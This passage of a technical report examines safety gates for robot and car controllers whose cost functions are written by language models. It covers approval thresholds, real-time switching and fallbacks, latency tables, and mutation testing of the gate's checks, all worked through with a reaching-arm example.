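Neither the driving paper nor Pershing and colleagues timed an approval. The longer driving summaries are about 60 words long and take about 15 seconds to read at a typical 240 words a minute. The merge itself took 10 seconds. Watching three 20-second simulated runs takes a minute, and reading code takes longer than either. Booth and colleagues' participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions in the hour they had, and more than half still ended with a faulty one.

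Let $f$ be the share of costs reaching the approver that are faulty, $d$ the share of those that the approver refuses, $L$ the loss from putting a faulty cost into use, and $D$ the price of asking once, including the occasional refusal of a sound cost. Asking is worthwhile when

$$f\,d\,L>D$$

If 3% of cost functions are faulty, as in Hey Robot's small trial, and the approver refuses half of those, asking is worthwhile only if the loss from using a faulty one is at least 67 times the burden of asking. The refusal rate is an assumption, and good automatic checks would lower the 3% and raise the threshold.

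Changes that can produce high forces meet this condition because $L$ is large. Lasting changes, such as a new default for every arm in a warehouse, also meet it because the fault would repeat for months, while the delay occurs only once. A change to make a passenger's ride slightly smoother usually does not meet it.

Asking rarely also keeps the approver attentive. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it, and frequent requests encourage it. In the example above, someone who approves everything unread will be right 97% of the time, so experience gives them little reason to start reading. As $d$ falls towards zero, the approval step stops providing protection but still causes the delay.

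Approving a range of values once reduces how often the gate has to ask. For the reaching arm, an engineer can approve every goal weight $g$ up to 21 with $p$ fixed at 190, since the solver proof covers that range. A request to "be faster" then needs no further approval unless it would raise $g$ above 21. The gate can ask only about new terms, changes to a safety penalty and results close to a limit.

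An approval should also apply only to the exact cost function and conditions that the operator saw. CoRAL rewrites its cost function when the arm keeps failing, and stores successful ones to reuse on similar tasks. If one approval covered every later rewrite, the operator would be approving functions that did not exist yet. Extending it to every reuse could let a cost function approved for one table run on another whose edge is in a different place.

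## Fitting the checks into real-time control

The checks take anything from a fraction of a second to hours, while the controller must compute a new command roughly every tenth of a second. The controller can keep using the old cost while the gate examines the new one, so a slow check delays the change the user asked for but doesn't cause the robot to miss a control cycle.

This works only if the gate does not take computing time from the controller. CoRAL's MPPI controller scores its samples in parallel on a desktop computer's main processor, so a gate that ran simulations on the same cores would slow the controller down. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (Baumann, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-tenth-scale model car that avoids a similar conflict by running its language model on the on-board computer's graphics processor and its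 MPC on the main processor. A gate needs similar separation, using either reserved cores or a second computer.

The delay from checking a cost function matters because the robot and the people around it keep moving. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s can travel 1 m during a 4-second check, so a cost function may pass the check for a state that the robot has already left.

### Switching from the old cost to the new one

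A safe switch takes six steps:

1. Load the new cost into a second solver while the first solver keeps controlling the robot.
2. Run the checks on the second solver.
3. Read the sensors again and compute a fresh trial plan from the present state.
4. Give control to the second solver between two control cycles.
5. Compare the first plans with the trajectory limits and with the simulated runs.
6. If a comparison fails, return to the fallback cost, or stop the robot if the fallback cost is unsafe too.

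The third step takes little more than one cycle of computation and can find a fault that the same test missed earlier. Suppose the reaching arm is at 0.2 m when the gate first tests version B with a one-second plan. The plan ends at 0.45 m, within the 0.82 m limit, so B passes. Meanwhile, the arm moves to 0.81 m under the old cost, version A, and comes to rest there after 2.4 seconds. From there, B's one-second plan ends at 0.90 m, so the gate rejects B.

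Trying to compute the fresh plan also shows whether one exists. *Robust Model Predictive Longitudinal Position Tracking Control for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2020) warns that a problem with a solution before a switch may have none after it, although the paper concerns switches between vehicle models, not costs. Baumann and colleagues give an example that could cause this. When asked to reverse the car, their language model set both the minimum and the maximum speed to −1 m/s. A car driving forwards at the switch is outside that range, so a solver that strictly enforces the limits would return no plan. Their car did reverse in a demonstration, so their software evidently tolerates such a start.

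This problem does not arise if the language model can change only the cost. The dynamics and constraints determine which motions are feasible, so a motion that was feasible under the old cost remains feasible under the new one, although the solver may fail to find it. This is another advantage of fixing the constraints, as Hey Robot does.

Where the constraints do change, the 2020 vehicle paper proposes that every controller plan only motions that satisfy the requirements of all the others. This leaves fewer motions to choose from. If the old limit for the reaching arm were 1.0 m and the new one 0.82 m, the arm would have to stay below 0.82 m even while the controller was using the old cost. *Novel Multi-objective Switched Model Predictive Control with Feasibility and Stability Guarantees* (Niepötter, Grimm and Cunis, 2025) proves that controllers with different objectives can each keep a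 feasible plan however a supervising program switches between them. One of its two frameworks also allows for disturbances. A cost newly written by a language model would have to meet the conditions of such a proof before the guarantee covered it.

In the fourth step, all the terms, weights and settings have to change together. For example, a new version of the arm's cost might triple both weights, from $g=10$ and $p=190$ to $g=30$ and $p=570$, which should leave the stopping point at 0.81 m. If the controller reads the new $g$ one cycle before the new $p$, the lowest-cost position for that cycle is 2.7 cm inside the person's area. The arm can move the extra 1.7 cm within the cycle and exceed the operator's 2 cm tolerance.

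The new solver should start from the trial plan of step three, because a solver without a good starting point may need longer than one cycle. In the vehicle paper, the computing load spiked during switches, especially to the backup system. The first solver should keep computing plans from the current state for a while after the switch, so that it can take over again within one cycle. This doubles the planning work during that time.

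The fifth step should last at least one horizon and restart whenever a staged cost enters a new stage. Cicek and colleagues report that structural errors in CoRAL's costs showed up as persistently high costs in the sampled motions, or as objects that did not move as the current subgoal required. The simulated runs provide the normal range for comparison. A low cost does not show that the function is correct, because a reversed sign can also produce one.

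After the gate returns to the fallback cost, the new cost should go through the whole procedure again. Otherwise the gate could alternate between two costs that produce conflicting motions, and the robot would finish neither task.

### When the fallback cost is unsafe too

The fallback cost was approved earlier, for a situation that may have ended. The user may have asked for the change because the old behaviour was dangerous. If someone tells the robot to keep further away from a child and the gate rejects the new cost, returning to the old one makes the robot drive close to the child again.

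The robot may also have changed the scene before the new cost failed. If CoRAL's arm has already lifted the cutting board, a fallback cost for pushing the board along the table no longer applies. If a camera has failed, both costs may depend on the same missing position.

The gate should test the fallback cost the same way it tests the new one, by computing a trial plan from the present state and comparing it with the trajectory limits. The first solver is still running, so the test adds almost no work. The robot should stop if the fallback plan breaks a limit, if the solver finds no plan, if an input is missing or out of date, or if the user's request was a complaint about safety.

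Fixed software has to carry out the stop without evaluating any cost function. The reaching arm needs only about 3 cm to stop, but standing still is not safe for every robot. A merging car may have to clear the lane first, and an arm that has trapped someone's hand has to release it. An engineer must define the stop for each robot and each phase of a task before the controller receives any new cost function.

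### A timeline from the model call to activation

In *Hey Robot!* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues timed each call to the language model. The seven seconds for a new cost function is the sum of three such calls and excludes the solver rebuild, which they did not time. The table combines their measurements with assumed figures for the rest.

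| Stage | Duration | Elapsed time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the old cost can serve the request | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | measured, Hey Robot |
| Write the new cost | 4.0 s | 5.9 s | measured, Hey Robot |
| Set the weights | 1.2 s | 7.1 s | measured, Hey Robot |
| Check the code and weights | 0.1 s | 7.2 s | assumed |
| Rebuild the solver | 3.0 s | 10.2 s | assumed |
| Record the robot's state and simulate from it | 4.0 s | 14.2 s | assumed |
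| Compute a trial plan from the present state | 0.1 s | 14.3 s | assumed, one control cycle |
| Wait for the next cycle and switch | 0.1 s | 14.4 s | assumed, longest wait |

The durations of the model calls have standard deviations of 1.04, 1.63 and 0.23 seconds. If the delays are independent, the standard deviation of their total is about 2 seconds. A request two standard deviations slower than average would take 11 seconds to reach the gate.

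The gate should finish work that does not depend on the robot's state, such as code analysis and the rebuild, before it records the state for the simulation. The recorded state is then 4.2 seconds old when the controller switches to the new cost function, and an arm moving at 0.25 m/s can travel 1.05 m in that time. If the gate recorded the state when the user spoke, the arm could travel 3.6 m before the switch.

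Four seconds of simulation is also very little, enough for only one of the 20-second runs in the earlier estimate for a Franka arm.

Running a language model on the robot removes the need for a network connection, but it is not necessarily faster. Baumann and colleagues timed two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, on the car's computer and on a desktop graphics card. They also tried quantized versions, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits.

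| Hardware | Model | Full version | Quantized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board computer (Jetson Orin AGX) | Phi-3-mini | 15.3 s | 4.8 s |
| On-board computer (Jetson Orin AGX) | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Desktop graphics card (RTX 3090) | Phi-3-mini | 2.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Desktop graphics card (RTX 3090) | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 s | 0.9 s |

These times are for answers of 50 to 154 tokens (pieces of words), enough for a list of new parameter values. A whole cost function takes longer. Assuming CoRAL's cutting-board function is about 1,000 tokens long, the quantized Qwen model would need about 45 seconds to write it on the car, at its measured rate of 22 tokens a second.

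Quantization slightly reduced how well the car followed instructions. In simulation, the fine-tuned Qwen model improved adherence by 52% over the default settings, and the quantized version improved it by 47%. For the instruction to drive less jerkily, the quantized model's settings made the ride about 3% worse than the default.

The car's MPC has a fixed formula, and new values reach it through a standard Robot Operating System function that changes settings in a running program. Avoiding a rebuild saves time, but it also removes a pause in which a gate could check the values, so the gate has to sit between the language model's answer and that function.

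### Keeping an approval valid until the switch

The state that the gate checked can differ from the state in which the cost takes effect, and there are several ways to deal with this. Except for reusing stored costs, the remedies here are untested design proposals.

The gate can check every state that the robot might reach before the switch. For a mobile robot moving at 2.5 m/s with a delay of 4.2 seconds, these states lie within a circle of radius 10.5 m, which covers about 350 square metres. Halving the delay reduces the area to a quarter. A solver proof can cover the whole region with little extra computation if the formula is simple enough. Simulation needs more. If the engineer divides the region into ten parts and runs 60 simulations in each, the 600 runs take 40 minutes at four seconds each.

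A larger region also leads to more refusals. Suppose version A of the arm's cost, which has a $p$ of 190, takes the edge of the person's area from the sensors. By the earlier formula, the intrusion stays within 2 cm as long as the edge is at 0.60 m or beyond. If the engineer wants the approval to cover an edge at 0.50 m, $p$ has to be at least 240, so the gate would refuse version A even if nobody ever came that close.

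**An expiry time.** An approval can lapse after a fixed time. If the checks cover people at least $D_{\min}$ away, the nearest person is at distance $D$, and the robot and the person approach each other at speeds $v_r$ and $v_p$, the approval remains valid for at least

$$t=\frac{D-D_{\min}}{v_r+v_p}$$

If a person is 4 m away and walking at 1.5 m/s, the robot is moving at 2.5 m/s, and the minimum distance is 2 m, then $t$ is half a second. A check that takes 4.2 seconds would expire before it finished. For it to still be valid, the nearest person would have to be almost 19 m away when it began, so in a busy corridor the gate might never load a new cost.

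For some cost functions, no expiry time is short enough. If version A's code fixes the edge at 0.80 m, the margin is only 1 cm. A person moving towards the arm at 0.5 m/s covers that distance in 0.02 seconds, a fifth of a control cycle, and version A then starts to become version E. Making the edge an input solves this problem.

It is usually better for an approval to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold than after a fixed time. This happens when the robot or a person leaves the checked region, or when the planner's physical model changes. In one test of CoRAL, Cicek and colleagues deliberately started with a mass estimate of 2 kg for a 0.25 kg cutting board, and the language model gradually corrected it. A simulated run that used the 2 kg estimate would be weak evidence about the pushes that the controller plans after the correction. A time limit is still useful as a second safeguard,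 for example when an operator answers a request ten minutes late.

Slowing the arm from 0.25 to 0.05 m/s for the last 4.2 seconds reduces its travel in that time from 1.05 m to 21 cm, but loses 3.4 seconds of work at the original speed. A full stop loses all 4.2 seconds. It keeps the arm's own position current, but people can still move. The software has to cap the commanded speed, because slowing the arm through the cost function would require another new cost function.

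Slowing a robot down during a check does not always make it safer. In the ramp-merge test of *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, the cautious weights kept the car at a safe distance while it had to yield, but the car was slow to return to its target speed after the merge. On a real road, a car that drove this cautiously during every check could hinder the traffic behind it.

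The engineer can write and test a library of approved cost functions in advance, each with the conditions in which it may run. The language model then only chooses one. If that choice takes 1.9 seconds, as a decision does in Hey Robot, and the trial plan and the switch take another 0.2 seconds, the change takes about 2.1 seconds instead of 14.4. The engineer can also approve a range of weights, such as goal weights up to 21 for the arm.

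CoRAL provides some evidence that reusing successful costs and contact strategies helps. In simulation, it succeeded in 50 of 60 runs with a memory of them and 42 of 60 without it. But the stored costs may not have been approved by anyone, and CoRAL selects them by similarity to the present task. With an approved library, the software should use sensors to confirm the entry conditions. For example, before switching from pushing to grasping, it should check that the board's handle sticks out far enough and that the board has stopped sliding.

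A library requires preparation. Ten cost functions allow 90 different switches from one to another, and each switch can fail from different starting states. A library also cannot serve a request that nobody anticipated, so that request has to go through the full procedure, or the robot has to decline it.

### Three settings compared

How much checking is possible depends mainly on what the robot can safely do in the meantime.

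| | New task for an arm at rest | New preference while driving | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's behaviour during the check | stands still | drives with the old cost | brakes or evades under fixed software |
| Time available | minutes or longer | seconds | less than a model call |
| Suitable source of the new cost | language model | library or approved range of weights | none |
| Checks before the switch | all, including approval by a person | entry conditions and trial plan | none, because no switch takes place |
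| Response to a refusal | stay at rest | keep the old cost if it is still safe | does not apply |

While an arm is at rest, the gate can run hundreds of simulations and wait for an operator, for as long as people are willing to wait. CoRAL's six tasks each took between 9 and 25 seconds on average on the real robot, so a 20-minute check for a single lift is hard to justify unless the arm will repeat the task or a failure would be serious. The arm stays still during the check, but someone may have moved the board or stepped closer, so the gate has to read the sensors again before the controller switches to the new cost function.

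A car cannot wait in the same way. Suppose a passenger asks for a quicker ride while the car is moving at 10 m/s. If the language model takes 3 seconds, as Hey Robot did for a change of weights, and the passenger takes 15 seconds to read the summary, the car will travel 180 m before the new weights apply. The simulated merges took about 10 seconds, so a merge that was about to begin when the passenger spoke could be over by then. A preference therefore has to be safe in whatever traffic comes next, or the software has to hold it back until the car reaches a situation the approval covers. The old weights are the natural fallback if they still suit the traffic.

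In an emergency, the robot should not wait for a new cost function. If a person steps out 5 m in front of a robot moving at 2.5 m/s, the robot reaches them in two seconds. The fastest answer that Baumann and colleagues measured on the car's own computer took 4.8 seconds, in which the robot would travel 12 m. Their system can also detect bad driving by itself, but that takes about 13 seconds. It looks at about two seconds of driving data, then calls the model once to judge the data and again to change the settings, at 5.5 seconds a call.

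Braking therefore has to come from limits and software that are already in place. Baumann and colleagues rely on the MPC's constraints for safety, but their language model can change several of them, including the speed limits and the margin to the edge of the road. A gate should keep a separate set of limits that no instruction can change. The word "stop" should trigger the brakes without passing through the language model and cancel any new cost function still waiting for approval.

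## Measuring what the checks together let through

Each check misses some faults, but their separate miss rates do not determine how many faults get past all of them. An engineer can measure that number by running the checks together on deliberately faulty cost functions and counting how many are accepted.

### Planting one fault at a time

Software engineers call this method mutation testing. They make one small change to a working program, such as replacing $\le$ with $\ge$, and run its tests on the altered copy. If every test still passes, the tests have a gap. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) argues that single changes are the hardest to detect, because further changes only give the tests more to find. This holds only if a second change never cancels the first.

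To test a set of checks, the engineer starts with cost functions known to be sound, for instance because robots have used them for months. If a check rejects one of these, that is a false rejection. The engineer then plants one fault in each of many copies and counts the false acceptances. The engineer has to run every check on every copy, even after another check has rejected it, to find out which faults several checks miss.

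The table does this for version A of the reaching arm, which starts at 0.2 m. The slope test requires the cost to rise at 0.82 m. The ranking test requires stopping at 0.78 m to cost less than stopping at 0.90 m. The three-second trial plan must stay below 0.82 m, and the simulated arm must end between 0.78 and 0.82 m.

| Planted change | Arm ends at | Slope test | Ranking test | Trial plan | Simulation |
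|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 m | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Penalty sign flipped | 1.50 m | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Edge of the area written as 80, not 0.80 | 1.00 m | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Goal taken from a box at 0.50 m | 0.50 m | passes | passes | passes | refused |
| Penalty weight divided by ten | 0.87 m | refused | refused | refused | refused |
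| Penalty weight multiplied by ten | 0.80 m | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Penalty term missing | 1.00 m | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Goal term missing | 0.20 m | passes | passes | passes | refused |

Multiplying the penalty weight by ten is harmless because the arm still stops within the operator's tolerance, so the gate should accept that copy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no program can decide in general whether a planted change alters a program's behaviour. The engineer needs evidence from outside the gate, such as a slow supervised run of the robot, before counting a change as a fault.

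The wrong goal and the missing goal term go undetected because the ranking test's only bad recording ends inside the person's area. Adding a bad recording that stops at 0.50 m would let the test catch both faults, and version A would still pass.

The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as the reversed distance term from Hey Robot or CoRAL's condition that starts the grasp too early. To plant a misread instruction, the engineer can submit an unchanged cost function with a different request, for example a sound cost function for keeping away from people with the instruction to follow someone. By the earlier rule for clean runs, the gate has to refuse 60 out of 60 faults of one kind to support a claim that it misses no more than about 5% of that kind.

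The faulty copies are also worth keeping. The steel-mill audit tool produced invalid proofs until its developers repaired it, and a later edit can break a gate in the same way. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a checker whose automatic tests include a deliberately broken model for each safety rule. If an edit makes the checker accept everything, those tests fail.

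### What planted faults have shown so far

No published study appears to have planted faults in generated robot costs to measure what a set of checks lets through. The nearest work on rewards is *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024). *muPRL* analysed 2,787 online posts to list real faults in reinforcement learning programs, including badly chosen reward weights, missing or unnecessary scaling, and rewards that ignore part of the possible behaviour. It then derived eight kinds of planted fault from the full list and used them to compare methods of generating test scenarios for trained agents.

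In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues aim to compare tools that explain an agent's behaviour. They too plan to plant reward faults, such as cutting the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5. Another planned fault makes a temperature sensor read 5 °C too high but leaves the reward code correct. They have no results yet.

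The most detailed results come from business planning problems, such as choosing how many products to make with limited machine time. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) planted 6,947 faults, one at a time, in 326 correct linear models. Their tests change a number in the problem, solve the model again and check that the best value responds as it must. For example, more machine time can never reduce the best possible profit. The table shows the faults most like those in a robot cost function.

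| Planted change | Nearest equivalent in a robot cost | Copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize and maximize exchanged | sign of the whole cost flipped | 326 | 100% |
| One term of the objective dropped | missing term | 647 | 44.2% |
| One number multiplied by ten | wrong unit or weight | 750 | 38.8% |
| One coefficient fixed in the code | hard-coded position | 755 | 38.8% |
| Two items' rates swapped | swapped object | 720 | 27.1% |
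| Whole objective doubled | cost on a different scale | 326 | 0% |

The tests flagged none of the 326 correct models. Li and Hai also tried a cruder test, which makes an extreme change to one number and flags the model if the best value moves by less than 5%. It detected more of the dropped terms (89.8%) than the other tests did, but it also flagged 54.9% of the correct models.

Doubling the objective is harmless in these models because the best decision stays the same, but in MPPI, rescaling the cost can change the motion. Whether a planted change counts as a fault therefore depends on the controller.

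Zadorojniy and colleagues had language models write the tests as well. On 97 planning problems, the tests detected 76% of planted faults when one model did all the work and 69% when a weaker model wrote the optimization models. Each case had about 200 planted faults, and the paper gives an error bound of nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the difference may be due to chance. All the planted faults were in constraints, so these rates don't cover faults in the objective, the part that corresponds to a cost function. On nine optimization models from outside the system, the tests rejected both faulty ones and two of the seven correct ones.

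### How misses combine

Suppose one check misses 20% of faults and another misses 10%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss $0.2\times0.1=2\%$. If the first check also misses every fault that the second one misses, the figure is 10%. For miss rates $a$ and $b$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=ab+r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the misses. With these rates, a modest correlation of 0.25 raises the combined miss rate from 2% to 5%.

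In the arm example, six of the planted changes are real faults. The slope test, the ranking test and the trial plan each miss two of them. All three test only for intrusion into the person's area, so they miss the same two faults, and using all three catches no more than using one. Together they miss a third of the faults, whereas they would miss one in 27, or about 4%, if their misses were independent.

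Li and Hai provide one of the few measurements of how much two checks overlap in the faults they catch. They ran their tests and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, on the same 108 planted faults. The language model judged each case five times, and the majority vote decided the result. Both methods detected 62 faults, only the language model detected 43, only the tests detected one, and two got past both. The tests therefore missed 45 faults and the language model missed three. If those misses were independent, about 1.25 faults would be expected to get past both. The observed two is close to that, but the numbers are too small to show whether the misses were related. The language model also rejected 11.7% of the correct models in the comparison, while the tests rejected none.

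False rejections accumulate as checks are added. If each of five checks wrongly rejects 2% of sound cost functions, the five together reject between 2% and 10% of them, or about 9.6% if the errors are independent.

When few cost functions are faulty, most refusals can be mistakes even if the gate is good. Suppose 3% of new cost functions are faulty, as in Hey Robot's small trial, and the gate misses 10% of the faulty ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 cost functions, it correctly refuses 27 and wrongly refuses 97. It accepts only three faulty ones, but nearly four out of five refusals are false alarms, so engineers may start to override the gate.

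### Why several checks miss the same fault

One common cause is that the same language model writes the cost function and its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) studied ordinary programming tasks and found that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault. Many of the others treated the faulty behaviour as correct. A summary that the same model writes for the approver can repeat the mistake.

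The remedy is to write the tests from the instruction before the cost function exists, or at least without showing the cost function to the test writer. Zadorojniy and colleagues keep the optimization model out of the test writer's prompt. But their system generates new tests and a new model until the two agree, and they would also agree if both were based on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

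A different author does not guarantee independence either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate developers often failed on the same inputs. One reason was that the developers had interpreted an ambiguous specification the same way.

Missing terms are especially hard to detect when the check uses the cost function itself to determine which terms should be there. Li and Hai's tests detected 42.9% of omitted constraints when they used a separate statement of the correct structure. When the tests took that structure from the generated model, they detected none, because any constraint missing from the model was also missing from the tests. The gate's list of required terms should therefore come from someone who has not seen the generated code.

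Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, found a similar gap in robotics. They surveyed roughly 150 verifiers, meaning any person, program or model that scores a robot's behaviour, and concluded that the cheaper and more readily available a score is, the less it tells about the task. Their discussion of rules written by language models compares three systems:

- Eureka generates reward functions, trains a policy with each one, and ranks them by a separate measure of success at the task.
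- Code-as-Monitor generates code that watches for violated constraints while the robot works. Before use, it tests only whether the code runs.
- ReKep writes goals as constraints between points on objects, and a solver turns them into motion. This makes it the closest of the three to a generated cost.

According to Wan and colleagues, neither Code-as-Monitor nor ReKep compares the constraints it generates with what the task requires. Eureka makes that comparison with a separate measure, but only after training. For an optimizing controller, the comparison can be made in simulation before the controller uses the cost function, as long as the language model that wrote the cost function does not also write the success conditions.

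Sending refusals back to a language model turns its revisions into a search for a version that passes. Wan and colleagues warn that error rates measured on ordinary examples are too low when a search produces the candidates. They suggest scoring the results with verifiers not used in the search, then dividing the improvement in those scores by the improvement in the original verifier's score.

An engineer can calculate the same ratio for a gate using held-out tests, which are kept out of the feedback. Suppose revision raises the pass rate from 40% to 90% on the tests used for feedback, but only from 40% to 50% on the held-out tests. The ratio is $10/50=0.2$, so only a fifth of the apparent improvement carries over to the held-out tests.

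A shared simulator causes a different kind of overlap, because one wrong friction value causes errors in both the controller and the gate. The engineer can plant this fault by changing the friction in the test world but not in the controller. A shared map or camera has the widest effect because every check that needs an object's position may depend on it.

### The seven faults against the five checks

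In the table below, "finds" means that a check set up as described in the earlier sections should catch nearly every fault of that kind, and "misses" means that it catches few or none. Entries marked "measured" are based on published trials. Those marked "derived" are based on the mathematics, how the software works or the reaching arm, and those marked "judged" are based on reasoning alone.

| Fault | Code, weights and mathematics | Ranking test | Simulated runs | Trajectory limits | Human approval |
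|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | misses (judged) |
| Numerical fault | finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | misses (judged) |
| Wrong sign, unit, frame or object | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (measured) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (judged) |
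| Badly balanced weights | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (measured) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (measured) |
| Cost that an unwanted motion satisfies | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (judged) | sometimes finds (judged) | sometimes finds (judged) | sometimes finds (measured) |
| Misread instruction | misses (judged) | sometimes finds (judged) | sometimes finds (judged) | misses (judged) | sometimes finds (judged) |
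| Sound cost in the wrong situation | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (derived) | sometimes finds (judged) |

Only four of the 35 entries are measured, and none of them involved a generated cost for an optimizing controller. The entry for wrong objects comes from Luo and colleagues' tests of learned visual rewards. The two for weights come from Knox and colleagues' checks of hand-written driving rewards and from experts who designed rewards in Booth and colleagues' study. The entry for unwanted motion comes from two people's ratings of videos of trained robots.

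The first two rows show why the code check should come first. It reads the whole function, including late stages that a simulation may never reach.

Every entry for a misread instruction is a judgement, not a measurement. This is the largest gap in the evidence, since people are supposed to be the main protection against this fault and nobody has measured how often they notice it. An engineer could measure this by mixing planted misreadings into the proposals that operators review, with software that keeps them from reaching the robot. Regular planted faults would also give operators a reason to keep reading proposals.

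How a proposal is presented probably makes a large difference to whether people notice its flaws. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with a game-playing agent that could not see its own ship. When non-experts saw images designed to explain the agent's behaviour, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

### A fault that passes every check

The earlier checks found version E only when they had the person's true position. Suppose someone has knocked the camera, so it reports every position 10 cm too far from the arm's base. The person's area starts at 0.70 m, but the software places its start at 0.80 m, the value in E's code.

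Version E then passes every check. The code is valid, and the slope at 0.82 m is $+4.0$, as for version A. The recordings are in the right order, the simulated arm intrudes by 1 cm, and the trial plan ends at 0.81 m, below the limit of 0.82 m. The operator's live image is also wrong, because the software uses the same faulty calibration to draw the stopping point. The point appears 1 cm inside the person's area, the operator approves, and the real arm goes 11 cm inside.

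Replacing the fixed number with a sensor reading would not help, because the sensor reads 0.80 m. Adding more checks of the same kind would not help either. Five independent checks that each miss 20% of faults would together miss about 0.03%. But if the camera is out of place for 1% of new cost functions, the gate's false acceptance rate for that fault cannot be below 1%.

*SafeDSE* (2026) describes this limit in software that schedules safety-critical programs. Its verifier shares no code with the program it checks and recalculates every result. But both use the same input, so an error there affects both. Every safety argument the system produces includes the assumption that this input is correct.

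A measurement that does not depend on the camera would reveal the fault in E, and the easiest one uses the arm's joint sensors. If the software calculates the arm's position from the joint angles and draws it on the live image, the drawn arm appears 10 cm away from the real one. The gate can make the same comparison automatically by moving the arm slowly to a marked point and checking where the arm appears in the camera image.

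The comparison has to be precise because version A uses 1 cm of the 2 cm tolerance, leaving only 1 cm for measurement error. With the 3.5 cm error calculated earlier for Hong and colleagues' kitchen robot, the arm would go 4.5 cm inside the area. To stay within the tolerance, the cost function would have to place the area's edge about 2.6 cm closer to the arm than the camera measures it to be.

Comparing the camera image with the joint sensor readings reveals a displaced camera but not an outdated image. If the image froze before the person stepped closer, the arm at rest would still appear where the joint sensors place it. A separate laser scanner that measures the distance to the person would reveal the discrepancy if the software compares its reading with the camera's before merging the two into one map.
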